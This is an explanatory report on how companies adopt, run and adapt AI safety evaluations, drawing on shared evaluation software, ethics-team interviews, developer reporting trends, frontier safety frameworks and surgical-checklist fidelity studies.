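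Speed mattered for the same reason. The team aimed to finish each analysis within 15 to 20 minutes, because a comment that arrived an hour later might come after the review had ended.

The comparison was not a controlled experiment, and more changed than where the reports appeared. The nightly analysis covered all the existing code, while the comments normally covered only new problems. A bug that has sat in an app for two years without causing trouble is less urgent than one a programmer is about to add, and it may be harder to fix. We therefore can't attribute the whole rise, from near zero to 70%, to better timing, but the rise is so large that how the reports were delivered probably accounts for a good part of it.

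Separate reports can work when it is someone's job to deal with them. Facebook's other analysis tool, Zoncolan, looks for security problems. It also posts comments during code review, but security engineers can search and sort its full list of findings separately and pass serious ones to product teams. More than 80% of Zoncolan's reports led to action. A company could reasonably send a weekly report of benchmark results to a dedicated safety team, but sending it to 200 product engineers would probably achieve little.

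The parallel with AI safety tests is closest for companies that build on existing models. A programmer who changes a chatbot's standing instructions could get safety test results during code review and undo the change the same day. A benchmark score for a newly trained model is harder to act on, because it doesn't point to a faulty line of code, and fixing the problem may mean weeks of further training.

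A test that has to finish during code review must also be short, which makes it less precise. If a model gives harmful answers 10% of the time, a test with 50 questions has a margin of error of about eight percentage points, compared with about two points for a test with 1,000 questions. A company could use the short test to catch large mistakes in everyday changes and keep the full benchmark for releases.

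### What shared software removes

Each benchmark in the 31-benchmark study had its own code and its own faults. Shared evaluation software can spare users much of this trouble. The best-known example is Inspect, which the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) released for free in May 2024.

As *BenchMarker* (2026) describes it, a test in Inspect has three parts: a task that contains the questions, a solver that answers them, and a scorer that judges the answers. Because the parts are separate, an engineer can run the same questions on a different model without rewriting the rest of the test. According to its documentation, UK AISI's *Inspect*, Inspect also has built-in ways to let a model use tools, hold longer conversations and mark another model's answers. It keeps detailed logs, so an engineer can check whether a model failed a question or the software broke.

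A companion project, Inspect Evals, contains ready-made versions of published benchmarks. It had more than 70 tests when Abbas and colleagues described it in 2025, and UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* now puts the number at more than 200. Inspect Evals' maintainers say on the fundraising site Manifund that the alternative would be "unmaintained research code from individual repos".

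Someone still has to make the repairs, but one group can make them for everyone. Abbas and colleagues organised volunteers into five-week programmes, each with five to ten engineers and a manager. The volunteers planned how to rebuild a benchmark in Inspect, wrote the code, and reviewed each other's work. They also read the logs to check that a capable model or a person could complete the questions.

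Running a large benchmark on a leading model can be expensive, so volunteers often checked only a random sample, spending up to $100 or using 10% to 20% of the questions. These checks could miss a fault that affected only a few questions, and the fault would then reach everyone who used the shared version. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Because the fault would affect all users in the same way, their scores may still be comparable, even if they are wrong.

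Maintaining the collection is still a lot of work. Generality Labs, the London non-profit that now maintains Inspect Evals, accepts code only from people it has approved in advance. Anyone else can report a fault or add a listing that points to a benchmark they host themselves. Authors can easily share a new benchmark this way, but users of a listed benchmark depend on its author to keep it working.

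Inspect alone isn't enough for large evaluations, which also need a safe place to run model-written code, a way to control spending, and enough computing power. UK AISI says every team attempting serious evaluation has had to develop much of this from scratch, so the institute has started publishing its own methods and some of its supporting software. Inspect also can't determine whether a benchmark's questions resemble those a hospital's patients ask.

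Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains in unusual detail why Apollo, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, decided to switch from its own evaluation software to Inspect. Apollo worried that Inspect would give it less control and suit its needs less well, and that moving its existing tests could take weeks and introduce new bugs. But it had found it "quite painful" to convert its tests for partners who used different software, and it expected Inspect to provide features that would take Apollo months to build.

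Apollo tried Inspect for three months before deciding to build all its new tests in it. Apollo ran into various problems during the trial, but Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within hours and added some features by the next morning. The chance to try the tool first, which Rogers calls trialability, mattered here, and so did the quick support, which Rogers's five attributes don't cover.

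Few organisations could spend that long on a trial. UK AISI and Inspect Evals' maintainers name users including Apollo, the evaluation group METR and government institutes in Britain and the United States, all of which test models as a large part of their work. Their experience is good evidence that shared software helps specialists, but much weaker evidence that it helps a product team with one engineer to spare and a launch next week, although that team would gain the most from a test that already works.

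## Who decides inside a company and what the decision rewards

Suppose an engineer at a company that sells a customer-service chatbot has a published safety benchmark working and wants to run it before every release. The engineer can propose this but usually can't approve it. A manager has to free up the engineer's time, someone with a budget has to pay for the computing, and the product manager has to accept a later launch if the test finds a problem. The company's lawyers will probably ask to see the score before anyone publishes it.

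The product team bears most of the burden of adopting a safety tool, and its managers judge it mainly on shipping the product and winning customers. Much of the benefit goes to others, such as customers who are spared a flaw in the product.

This can stop a useful test. Suppose the test costs $100,000 in staff time, computing and delay, and has a 5% chance of finding a serious flaw that the company can then fix cheaply. If the flaw reached customers, it would cost the company $1 million and the customers another $3 million.

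| | Counting the company's losses only | Counting customers' losses too |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the flaw after launch | $1 million | $4 million |
| Average saving from the test | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| Cost of the test | $100,000 | $100,000 |

The test is worth twice what it costs, but a company that counts only its own losses will skip it. If a customer whose contract would bring in $60,000 of profit refuses to sign without seeing a score, the company's average gain from testing rises to $110,000. The company then runs the test, although the benchmark hasn't improved.

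### What ethics staff can change

A company's ethics or safety staff are the most likely to argue for the test. Between February and July 2023, Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies (*Minimum Viable Ethics*, 2024).

These staff had a good deal of control over measuring problems and much less over fixing them. Fixing a problem may delay a launch or remove a feature, while measuring it doesn't interfere with anyone's plans. One applied scientist, called in three months before a major launch, summed up the instructions as "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." That company already had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures.

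Another participant's team had built a fairness metric into the system its company used to compare versions of a product. Every engineer who ran a comparison could see the metric, but the participant said getting people to act on it was a separate matter. In Proctor's terms, a tool like this can have high adoption and penetration without changing the product.

Many participants accepted this arrangement. They saw their job as supplying good information, and thought product managers were better placed to weigh it against cost and usefulness. Their view is reasonable, but the arrangement leaves the final decision with the person who has the most to lose from a delay.

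Ethics staff also struggled to put a value on their work, because when they prevent a harm there may be nothing to count. An engineer who wants to improve a recommendation system, by contrast, can promise a rise in the company's main business metric by the end of the quarter.

Ethics workers were most successful when they described an ethical problem as something the company already worried about, usually a legal requirement, poor product quality or a crisis in the press. They also spent a lot of time getting to know product teams, because often nobody was obliged to tell them what was about to launch. Some picked small problems they could fix quickly, to show that working with them was worthwhile. Others agreed shared targets with product teams, so that the ethics work counted towards both teams' goals.

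Formal release reviews gave ethics staff more power. At one company the review was voluntary at first, and ethics staff had to go from team to team asking people to take part. With support from senior leaders, it later became compulsory, alongside the existing reviews for privacy, security and accessibility. Product teams then expected the review and had to think about possible harms beforehand. Reviewers could require essential changes before a launch and leave slower ones for a later version.

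The title *Minimum Viable Ethics* refers to a drawback of relying on legal and commercial arguments, which is that harms they don't cover are hard to get fixed. Suppose a chatbot gives worse advice to the 2% of its users who write in a particular dialect. This may break no law, barely affect average satisfaction and never reach the newspapers. An ethics team that depends on arguments about legal risk, user satisfaction and bad press would have trouble getting anyone to fix it.

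Jobs on these teams were insecure. Several participants lost theirs before or after their interviews, and one described a company that had laid off a senior ethics employee and informally asked a volunteer to continue some of the work. A safety test that depends on such a team is unlikely to stay in use if the team is cut.

Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed only people working on ethics, and a product manager might describe the same disputes as sensible decisions about weak or speculative concerns. The interviews are also more than three years old. They are still useful evidence of how a company can employ ethics specialists, adopt their tools and leave its products much the same.

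### A simulated company

Using a risk framework requires authority even more than using a benchmark does, because many of its recommendations call for organisational decisions. Simons and Broniatowski (2026), in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*, tested NIST's risk framework on four simulated employees of a lender, with no human participants. The language model GPT-5.5 played all four, from a top executive to a "system owner" responsible for running one AI system.

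Each prompt gave the model a role and a problem involving one of two AI systems. One system calculated a borrower's risk score, and the other was an assistant that helped staff assess loan applications. The problems were a poorly justified refusal, an apparent difference in lending to a legally protected group, and staff gradually relying too much on the AI. Five runs of each combination produced 120 answers, which a language model then scored.

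All 120 answers got full marks for understanding the role, turning the framework into suitable tasks and identifying who was responsible for what. They differed in whether the warning reached someone who could act on it, and whether the resulting decision got back to the people who had to carry it out.

| Role | Answers with a strong connection to authority |
|---|---|
| Top executive | 30 of 30 |
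| Line executive | 19 of 30 |
| Middle manager | 6 of 30 |
| System owner | 3 of 30 |

Only 22 of the 120 answers included a plausible way to reduce the risk, 17 for the risk-scoring system and five for the assistant. A risk score has thresholds and error rates that a company can monitor and adjust. The assistant's risks came partly from how staff used it, which is harder to see and correct.

Results also varied with the type of problem. Answers about a possible difference in lending to a protected group met the scorer's standard for useful governance in 28 of 40 cases, compared with 13 of 40 for answers about staff relying too much on the AI. Simons and Broniatowski suggest that the lending answers did better because people at every level recognise the problem as a legal threat. Ethics staff said something similar about which arguments worked.

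The experiment is very weak evidence about real companies. GPT-5.5 learned from many texts in which executives make decisions and junior staff write reports, so it would probably reproduce that pattern whether or not the framework caused any difficulty. The scoring also built in part of the result, because each answer's overall governance mark was the lowest of its four component marks. A detailed and practical plan from a middle manager therefore failed if it didn't reach a decision-maker.

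Simons and Broniatowski say the study isn't meant to predict how real people would behave, and they want to repeat it with human teams. For now, it provides a testable prediction that training system owners to use a framework will achieve little unless they also have a way to reach someone who can stop or change the system.

### What 186 developer reports contain

What companies choose to publish is better evidence of what they reward. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers released with their models between 2018 and 2025. They also collected 248 later sources, such as research papers and leaderboards. Outsiders wrote 211 of these, developers wrote 17, and the other 20 were developers' reports on both their own models and competitors'.

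The study covered seven topics: bias, sensitive content (such as hate speech), unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and screen harmful content. Reviewers scored each report from 0 to 3 on each topic.

- 0: the report has no evaluation of the topic.
- 1: it mentions the topic vaguely, for example by saying that the developer checks for bias.
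- 2: it gives a concrete result, such as a benchmark score, but too little about the method.
- 3: it gives enough detail for a reader to understand the result properly or repeat the test.

For environmental and financial costs, a developer could get a 1 just by stating what hardware it used or how long training took.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' averaged 2.64. The developers' figure seems to include reports they published after launch, because the 186 launch reports alone averaged about 0.56. Volunteers did the scoring. When two of them scored the same item independently, they gave the same score 85% of the time and were within one point of each other 96% of the time.

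The two averages are not quite comparable. A developer got a zero for every topic its report left out, while an academic paper about bias wasn't marked down for leaving out carbon emissions. Across 186 launch reports and seven topics, developers left 873 of 1,302 entries (67%) blank. The remaining entries averaged about 1.7, still below the outsiders' average but much closer to it. Developers therefore score lower mainly because they usually publish nothing on a topic, rather than because they describe their tests badly.

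Half of the launch reports had nothing on sensitive content, and the share was higher for bias (67%), privacy (83%) and working conditions (92%). Outsiders can test a public model for bias, but they can't find out what a company paid its data labellers or how much electricity it used. The study found no outside evaluations of working conditions.

### Why companies stopped reporting

Developers used to report more on some of these topics. The table gives yearly averages for launch reports, calculated from the study's quarterly figures.

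| Year | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.71 | 0.94 | 1.12 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.58 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.94 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.81 |

The quarterly figures for environmental costs fell even further, from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Reporting on bias fell to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 and then rose to 1.09 in the third. The rise may not mean much, because that quarter included only 11 models.

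A company that published its energy use in 2022 must have had a way to produce the figure. If it has since stopped, the more likely explanation is that it now has less reason to publish or more reason not to, unless the work has become much harder. If no company had ever reported its energy use, we couldn't tell whether the obstacle was difficulty or unwillingness.

Some companies reported less detail over time, so new companies may have lowered the average but can't fully explain the drop. Reuel and colleagues compared successive models from the same company and found that Meta gave detailed bias results for its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models, but only vague mentions for the most recent model in the study. Google and Anthropic showed similar declines.

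The argument is stronger for environmental impact than for bias. Energy use is a physical quantity, and a company that pays for electricity or rents processors by the hour should know roughly how much it used. Emissions can be harder to work out. One interviewee complained that some computing suppliers won't even reveal a data centre's postcode. But a company could still publish its hardware and training time. A bias test from 2022, however, may be out of date, and one academic interviewee thought there were no suitable tests for something so dependent on context.

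Interviewees gave reasons that fit the incentive explanation. One, who worked on evaluations at a company, called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Another company employee said bias was not a priority and that, in the current political climate, "it's something we downplay." Reporting on sensitive content fell much less, and an academic interviewee noted that companies already treat toxic output as a risk to their reputation.

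The study measures only what companies reported, so they may have continued to test for bias and kept the results private. Sometimes they published results much later. OpenAI published fairness results for GPT-3.5 about a year and a half after releasing the model, too late for customers who had already chosen it.

### The companies' side

Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people: five at companies, two at non-profits, two at universities and one at a civil society organisation. The researchers found them through their own contacts, so the interviewees may not be typical. The most direct account of incentives came from a model designer at a company, who said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." This is one person's description, but it is close to what ethics staff at other companies had told Ahlawat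 and colleagues two years earlier.

Companies also have better reasons for not using a published test, such as a shortage of staff. An interviewee at a non-profit developer said it lacked research staff for this work, and a company evaluator said that designing new methods took an enormous amount of time. This explanation is more plausible for a small firm than for a company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, since the larger company could hire a few more evaluators but has decided to spend the money on something else.

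Many fairness methods from academic papers assume that a company knows each user's race or sex, but the ethics staff interviewed in 2023 often didn't have this information. Some used language, region or postcode as a rough substitute. At one social media company, the ethics team invented a simple measure of how much the platform's quality varied from user to user, hoping that reducing the variation would also reduce differences between groups. It was sensible for the team to reject the published metrics, since it couldn't have calculated them.

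A private test may also be better than a public one because a company can base it on its own customers' questions, keep it out of training data and update it whenever the product changes. This explains why the company doesn't run the public benchmark, but it could still publish a summary of its private results.

Fear of legal trouble or bad publicity explains the silence better. Suppose two companies run the same bias test and both find serious problems. The one that publishes gives journalists, competitors and lawyers something to quote, while the other looks no worse than before. The same fear can discourage testing, because a company with a written record of a flaw may be in a weaker legal position than one that never tested for it. Reuel and colleagues suggest legal protection for companies that report results in good faith, which would reduce the legal risk.

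Outsiders can't easily check these reasons, because a company that has no suitable test can give the same explanation as one that would rather not know the result.

### Practices that a competitor already has

One way to check whether something is too difficult is to see whether a similar company has already done it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a study by SaferAI (first published in December 2025 and since revised), makes this comparison for the safety frameworks of 12 AI companies. These frameworks are the companies' policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks from their most advanced models.

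The researchers scored each framework on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. A framework scored 0% on a criterion it didn't mention and 100% on one it met to the highest standard. Firm commitments ("we will") scored higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Overall scores, which are weighted averages, ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

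The researchers then calculated that a company that matched the highest-scoring company on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Best practices combined | Median company | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides and who checks) | 75% | 20% | 55 |
| Treating risks | 54% | 21% | 33 |
| Identifying risks | 47% | 16% | 31 |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 39% | 17% | 22 |

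If every company scores badly on a practice, it may be because nobody knows how to do it. For example, no company's framework stated the probability of severe harm it would accept, and methods for estimating that probability may not exist yet. A large gap between the best company and the median suggests that the practice is possible but most companies haven't adopted it.

The clearest examples are in governance. Anthropic scored 75% for having a senior officer responsible for its framework, and G42, a company based in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for its management risk committee. The median score on each criterion was 0%. Neither practice requires a scientific breakthrough, and banks have long had risk officers and risk committees.

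This argument has a few weaknesses. The study scores written promises, and companies don't always keep them. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised in its framework to share test results. Companies can also make promises more easily when their models are unlikely to trigger them, and companies outside the five leading developers had the top score on 16 of the 65 criteria. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which sets the standard on several governance criteria. A company that could copy any one of these practices might not have the staff to copy them all at once.

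A company might also write less down to limit its legal risk. Under California law, it can face a fine for breaking its own published framework, so a vague promise is safer than a precise one. A company that manages its risks well could therefore get a low score because its lawyers are cautious about what it publishes.

The frameworks are still among the best public records of who can stop a release. Ten of the 12 companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead, but seven scored 10% or less for having anyone whose role is to challenge the decision. In the versions SaferAI assessed, OpenAI's leaders had the final say and could act without the company's safety advisory group, although the board could reverse their decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer responsible for the framework made the decision. Only Microsoft, G42 and Anthropic scored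 more than 10% for internal audit, in which staff who don't report to the decision-makers check whether the company did what it promised.

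## Using a tool as designed, and changing it to fit

Even if a company pays for a safety benchmark and makes it part of every release review, its engineers may not run it as designed. They might skip the slow questions, test an earlier version of the model, or replace the scoring rule with a cheaper one. In Proctor's terms, the tool has high adoption but low fidelity. Changes like these can ruin a test or make it more useful.

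### The parts of fidelity

Carroll, Patterson and colleagues (2007), in *A conceptual framework for implementation fidelity*, divide fidelity into four parts. Content is the "active ingredients" that people deliver. Coverage is the share of the intended recipients who get them. Frequency and duration are how often and for how long they get them. (Carroll and colleagues call the four together "adherence", which is a different use of the word from Pathman's.)

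Fidelity is often low even in programmes that researchers are watching. In one residential drug treatment programme for adolescents, staff logged about half the prescribed hours of treatment.

The table scores an invented case. The designers of a jailbreak benchmark tell users to ask each of 300 questions once on its own and once with each of five jailbreaks, for a total of 1,800 prompts. A company with eight models uses the benchmark as follows.

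| Part | Designers' instructions | What the company does | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 1,800 prompts | 900 prompts, leaving out three of the jailbreaks | 50% |
| Coverage | All eight models | Six models | 75% |
| Frequency | Every month | Every second month | 50% |
| Duration | The 12 months a model is on sale | The first six months | 50% |

The company could truthfully say that it runs the benchmark on most of its models, but it sends only 16,200 of the 172,800 prompts the designers intended, or about 9%.

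That total gives every prompt equal weight, which is probably wrong. If attackers mostly use the three jailbreaks that the company left out, the company has lost much more than half the value of the content. If its models didn't change after the first six months, it may have lost very little by stopping. The four separate scores are therefore more useful than the total.

Carroll and colleagues list four influences on fidelity: how complex and how clearly described the intervention is, what support people get, how well they deliver it, and how they and the recipients respond to it. The evidence was best for clarity. In one study, GPs reported following clear, detailed recommendations almost twice as often as vague ones. No study up to 2007 had measured how support such as manuals, training and feedback affects fidelity.

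The quality of delivery also matters for benchmarks. An engineer who regards the test as a formality could send all 1,800 prompts on schedule without reading the answers, and the company would still score 100% on all four parts.

### The surgical checklist in eight hospitals

Medicine's best-known argument about fidelity concerns the World Health Organization's Surgical Safety Checklist. The original version has 19 items, which the surgical team goes through aloud at three points: before the anaesthetic ("sign-in"), before the first cut ("time-out") and before the patient leaves the operating room ("sign-out"). The items include confirming the patient's identity, having team members introduce themselves by name and role, and checking that no sponges remain inside the patient.

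Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries, including Canada, India and Tanzania. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced it and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%.

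The hospitals had a lot of help. Each had a local leader and the support of its management. The researchers told each leader about weaknesses they had found at that hospital, and they visited every site. Staff translated the checklist where necessary and adjusted it to their own routines. Three hospitals also changed where they gave patients antibiotics, because patients waiting on a ward often got them late.

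Even so, surgical teams often missed steps. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety measures, such as giving antibiotics within the hour before the first cut. The share of patients who got all six rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. The researchers couldn't measure how often teams did the introductions and briefings.

The results for individual hospitals don't show a simple link between completing these steps and avoiding complications. At one hospital, 94% of patients got all six measures both before and after, yet complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. At another, no patient got all six in either period, and complications fell from 21.4% to 5.5%.

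The second hospital's result is easier to explain. The share of its patients who got antibiotics correctly rose from 30% to 96%, and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The combined measure didn't show this improvement because staff there rarely did two of the other steps. The first hospital's improvement may have come from something the researchers didn't measure, such as better communication. It could also have been due to chance, or to staff taking more care because they knew they were in a study.

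### The checklist across Ontario

The checklist spread quickly. Britain's National Health Service began a national programme within weeks of the study's publication, and from July 2010 Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months after.

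| | Eight-hospital study | Ontario study |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 | 101 |
| Cases before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% to 0.8% | 0.71% to 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% to 7.0% | 3.86% to 3.82% |

Neither of Ontario's changes was statistically significant, although the hospitals reported using the checklist in at least 98% of operations from July 2010 onwards. For deaths, the 95% confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds to a 3% increase. The study therefore rules out a reduction in deaths close to half, but not a smaller one that would still be worthwhile.

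Ontario is more comparable with the first study's four hospitals in high-income countries than with all eight of its hospitals. The death rate at those four fell from 0.9% to 0.6%, which could also have been chance, so the two studies' findings on deaths differ less than their headline results suggest. Their findings on complications still differ, because the rate fell from 10.3% to 7.1% at the four hospitals but hardly changed in Ontario.

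### What observers saw

Ontario's hospitals reported the 98% figure themselves. At each hospital, a coordinator, often an operating-room nurse, decided whether the team had completed the checklist. Lucian Leape, a Harvard expert on patient safety, doubted such reports in an editorial, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported '100%' compliance unlikely*.

*Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 operations with the patients' electronic records at a Copenhagen hospital that had its own 28-item version of the checklist. The records listed 89% of the items as completed, but the videos showed that staff completed 47%. Staff skipped the sign-out entirely in nine operations.

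The observers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud at the right time, so staff may have silently checked some items that weren't counted. But much of the checklist's purpose is to inform the rest of the team, and a silent check doesn't do that. All the videos came from one operating room, where the staff had agreed to be filmed, so ordinary practice might be worse.

Other studies describe several ways to complete the form without completing the checks:

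- In *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates*, 93% of patients had a checklist in their file, but only 22% of the checklists had every item ticked.
- In *Changes in safety climate and teamwork in the operating room*, teams mostly did the sign-in after the time-out, although it is meant to come before the anaesthetic.
- *A qualitative study comparing experiences of the surgical safety checklist in hospitals* describes British staff who filled in all the paperwork but were sometimes distracted or absent during the checks. At a hospital in a low-income country, a nurse ticked boxes according to what seemed to have happened.

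Teams are particularly likely to skip the sign-out. *Compliance of WHO Surgical Safety Checklist at a Pediatric Surgical Unit* cites a study of 100 operations in which teams did the sign-in in 99 cases, the time-out in 94 and the sign-out in two. One likely reason is that no particular event prompts the sign-out, whereas the anaesthetic prompts the sign-in and the first cut prompts the time-out. A company could easily make the same mistake by scheduling a safety test for "after launch". It would do better to tie the test to something that always happens, such as the first software update.

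### Why the two studies differ

Many critics of the Ontario study blamed poor delivery. They argued that hospitals had exaggerated their use of the checklist, and that staff who had to use it did so without enthusiasm. Ontario also had not required formal team training, which several studies that found large benefits had combined with the checklist.

A comparison of patients at a Dutch hospital seems to support the critics but is misleading. Urbach and colleagues report that staff there fully completed the checklist in 39% of operations after it became compulsory, and that the risk of death fell only for those patients. Their reply to critics, *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014), points out that staff most often skip the checklist in emergencies, when patients are most likely to die. Patients with a complete checklist would therefore have done better even if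 the checklist had no effect.

The reply argues that the early studies probably exaggerated the benefit. Halving deaths would mean preventing more deaths than perfect care could prevent, according to earlier research. Canadian hospitals had also required some of the items, such as marking the site of the operation, for years. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of a change from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time.

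The Ontario study has the same weak design, but surgical results tend to improve over time anyway, which should have made the checklist look better than it was. The Ontario records of complications are less reliable than the first study's, but deaths are hard to record incorrectly.

Both explanations are probably partly right. In 2015, Arvid Haugen and colleagues published a randomised trial in two Norwegian hospitals, which found that complications fell substantially with the checklist, though the overall fall in deaths wasn't statistically significant. So the checklist can help when hospitals introduce it carefully. The Ontario study is weak evidence about a checklist that people use faithfully, because nobody observed how completely the teams used theirs. It is much stronger evidence about requiring hospitals to use a checklist and letting them report their own compliance, which had little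 measurable effect.

### Data scientists who trusted the display

People can also use AI tools superficially. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000, the data behind it, a tutorial and an interpretability tool. Five used SHAP and six used InterpretML, which builds models simple enough to chart one input at a time.

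The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, so the model's predictions jumped at exactly 38. Then they asked the participants questions that should have led them to each fault.

| Problem | Participants who identified it |
|---|---|
| Average age filled in for some high earners | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
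| Education recorded twice, in two columns | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped into arbitrary bands | 3 of 11 |
| Data from 1994 may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |

The last result says little about the tools, because anyone could answer that question without looking at a chart.

Few participants could accurately describe what the displays showed. Some trusted the tools because they were publicly available. Participants tended to favour deploying the model even after they noticed something suspicious or when the researchers showed them nonsensical explanations. The more experienced data scientists did this less.

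No group worked without a tool, so the experiment doesn't show whether the displays made people less careful. It does show that people may not use a working tool well even after a tutorial. The charts correctly displayed the jump at 38, but most people didn't realise what it meant. This differs from LIME's unstable explanations, which are a fault in the tool itself.

### Choosing a fairness metric afterwards

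In the 2023 study by Agathe Balayn and colleagues, some practitioners made a different mistake by running every fairness metric in a toolkit and then picking among them. A made-up lending model shows the problem. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 600 in group A and 300 in group B would repay a loan.

| Metric | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable borrowers whom the bank approves | 480 of 600 (80%) | 240 of 300 (80%) |
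| All applicants whom the bank approves | 520 of 1,000 (52%) | 310 of 1,000 (31%) |
| Approved borrowers who repay | 480 of 520 (92%) | 240 of 310 (77%) |

The first row satisfies equal opportunity exactly, but the other two show large differences. A bank that calculated all three could truthfully publish only the first, and a critic could truthfully publish only the second. A realistic model can rarely equalise all three unless the groups repay at the same rate, so a bank has to decide which one matters for its product. It should write down that choice and the reason for it before it sees any results.

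Some practitioners instead change their product to fit the toolkit. Ahlawat and colleagues cite research in which practitioners altered their systems so that they could use a toolkit's metrics, even when the metrics didn't apply.

It isn't clear how common these mistakes are. Deng and colleagues found that practitioners still had limited training, and that tools often didn't suit their products. But only three of the 161 studies they reviewed used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe people at work and question them about it. Interviews alone would probably miss much of the misuse, since people who misread a chart don't know they misread it.

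### Testing a different version from the one released

A company can follow a benchmark's instructions exactly and still test a different version of the model from the one it releases. OpenAI was unusually open about this in its December 2024 system card for o1. It ran its standard tests for harmful answers on the version it released that month, but the tests for catastrophic risks and the outside experts' attempts to make the model misbehave used a "near-final" version. OpenAI judged that those results still applied because the later changes were small improvements, such as following instructions better.

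That may well have been true, but readers had no way to check it, and small changes can matter. In 2023, Xiangyu Qi and colleagues found that further training on harmless data could make a chatbot more likely to answer harmful requests.

A company can check for this without repeating the full test. Suppose the near-final model gave harmful answers to 5% of 1,000 questions. The company could ask the released model 200 of those questions, chosen at random. A rate near 5% would be reassuring, but an increase to 12% would be too large to be likely due to chance and would justify running the full test again.

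Engineers may also test a model without the filters and standing instructions that come with the product. This is a sensible way to find out what the model might do if the filters failed, but it doesn't measure how often customers will see a harmful answer.

Reporting standards can at least make such differences visible. Under STREAM, a 2025 standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, developers should state exactly which version of a model they tested and which safeguards were active. Reporting the four parts of fidelity would take only a few more lines: how much of the test the company ran, on which of its models, how often and until when.

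### Strict copying or adaptation

Supporters of strict copying argue that evidence applies only to the version researchers tested. If a hospital drops half the checklist, the eight-hospital study provides little evidence about whether the remaining half works. Supporters of adaptation reply that people will stop using a tool that doesn't suit them, or will tick the boxes and ignore the contents.

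The checklist's history offers support both for using a tool as designed and for changing it to fit. The eight hospitals all adjusted it to their routines and still had better results. The Copenhagen hospital's version had grown from 19 items to 28, and its staff completed about 13 of them in an average operation. They might have completed a larger share of a shorter list, although the study can't show this.

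Carroll and colleagues describe a middle position, in which people may change any part of an intervention that isn't essential to making it work. People can identify the essential parts by asking the designers or, better, by comparing results from places that used different parts. Carroll and colleagues say people should use the whole intervention if nobody knows which parts are essential.

This last rule suits medicine better than AI safety, because it protects a demonstrated benefit and few AI safety tools have one. A team that changes an untested checklist may just as easily improve it as make it worse.

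The essential parts of a benchmark depend on its purpose. Customers who want to compare two companies' models need both companies to use the same questions, scoring rule and settings. Different repairs to the benchmark's code can therefore make the comparison unreliable. A company that wants to know whether its medical chatbot is safe needs questions like the ones its patients ask. It can serve both purposes by running the original questions unchanged, adding 100 of its own, and reporting the two scores separately.

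### Customising a fairness checklist

Designers of AI safety tools often tell users to adapt them but rarely explain how. In *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize*, Madaio, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied what adapting a tool involves with 13 practitioners from seven organisations. They used a general AI fairness checklist that some of the researchers had helped write at Microsoft. Its introduction included an instruction to customise it.

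The items are broad. One is to test the system with people from all the relevant groups, even if it already meets the fairness criteria, because the system may cause harms that the criteria don't cover. To follow this, a team working on text prediction has to decide which groups are relevant, find people from each, and agree on what would count as harm.

Madaio and colleagues found that this takes a lot of negotiation and planning, which coworkers and employers tend not to value as real work. This work can also help a team agree on what it means by fairness. There was tension over who should own the process and therefore be accountable for the result.

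Three of the 13 had used this checklist before, and seven had never used any checklist in their work. The study is therefore better evidence of what teams face when they start to customise a tool than of what happens later. It didn't test whether customised versions find more problems or stay in use longer.

Customising can also remove something important without anyone noticing. Madaio and colleagues describe a team that modified a Data Card, a template for documenting a dataset, and then reused the modified version for another dataset that seemed similar. That version lacked sections that turned out to be crucial for the second dataset.

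A record of changes could help prevent this. Implementation researchers have a standard format for such records, called FRAME, which Shannon Wiltsey Stirman, Ana Baumann and Christopher Miller published in 2019. The table shows how the text-prediction team might use it to record a change to the item on user testing.

| FRAME question | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| When did the change happen? | Before the team first used the checklist |
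| Did the team plan it? | Yes |
| Who decided? | The product manager and two engineers |
| What did they change? | The content of one item |
| Who does the change affect? | This product team only |
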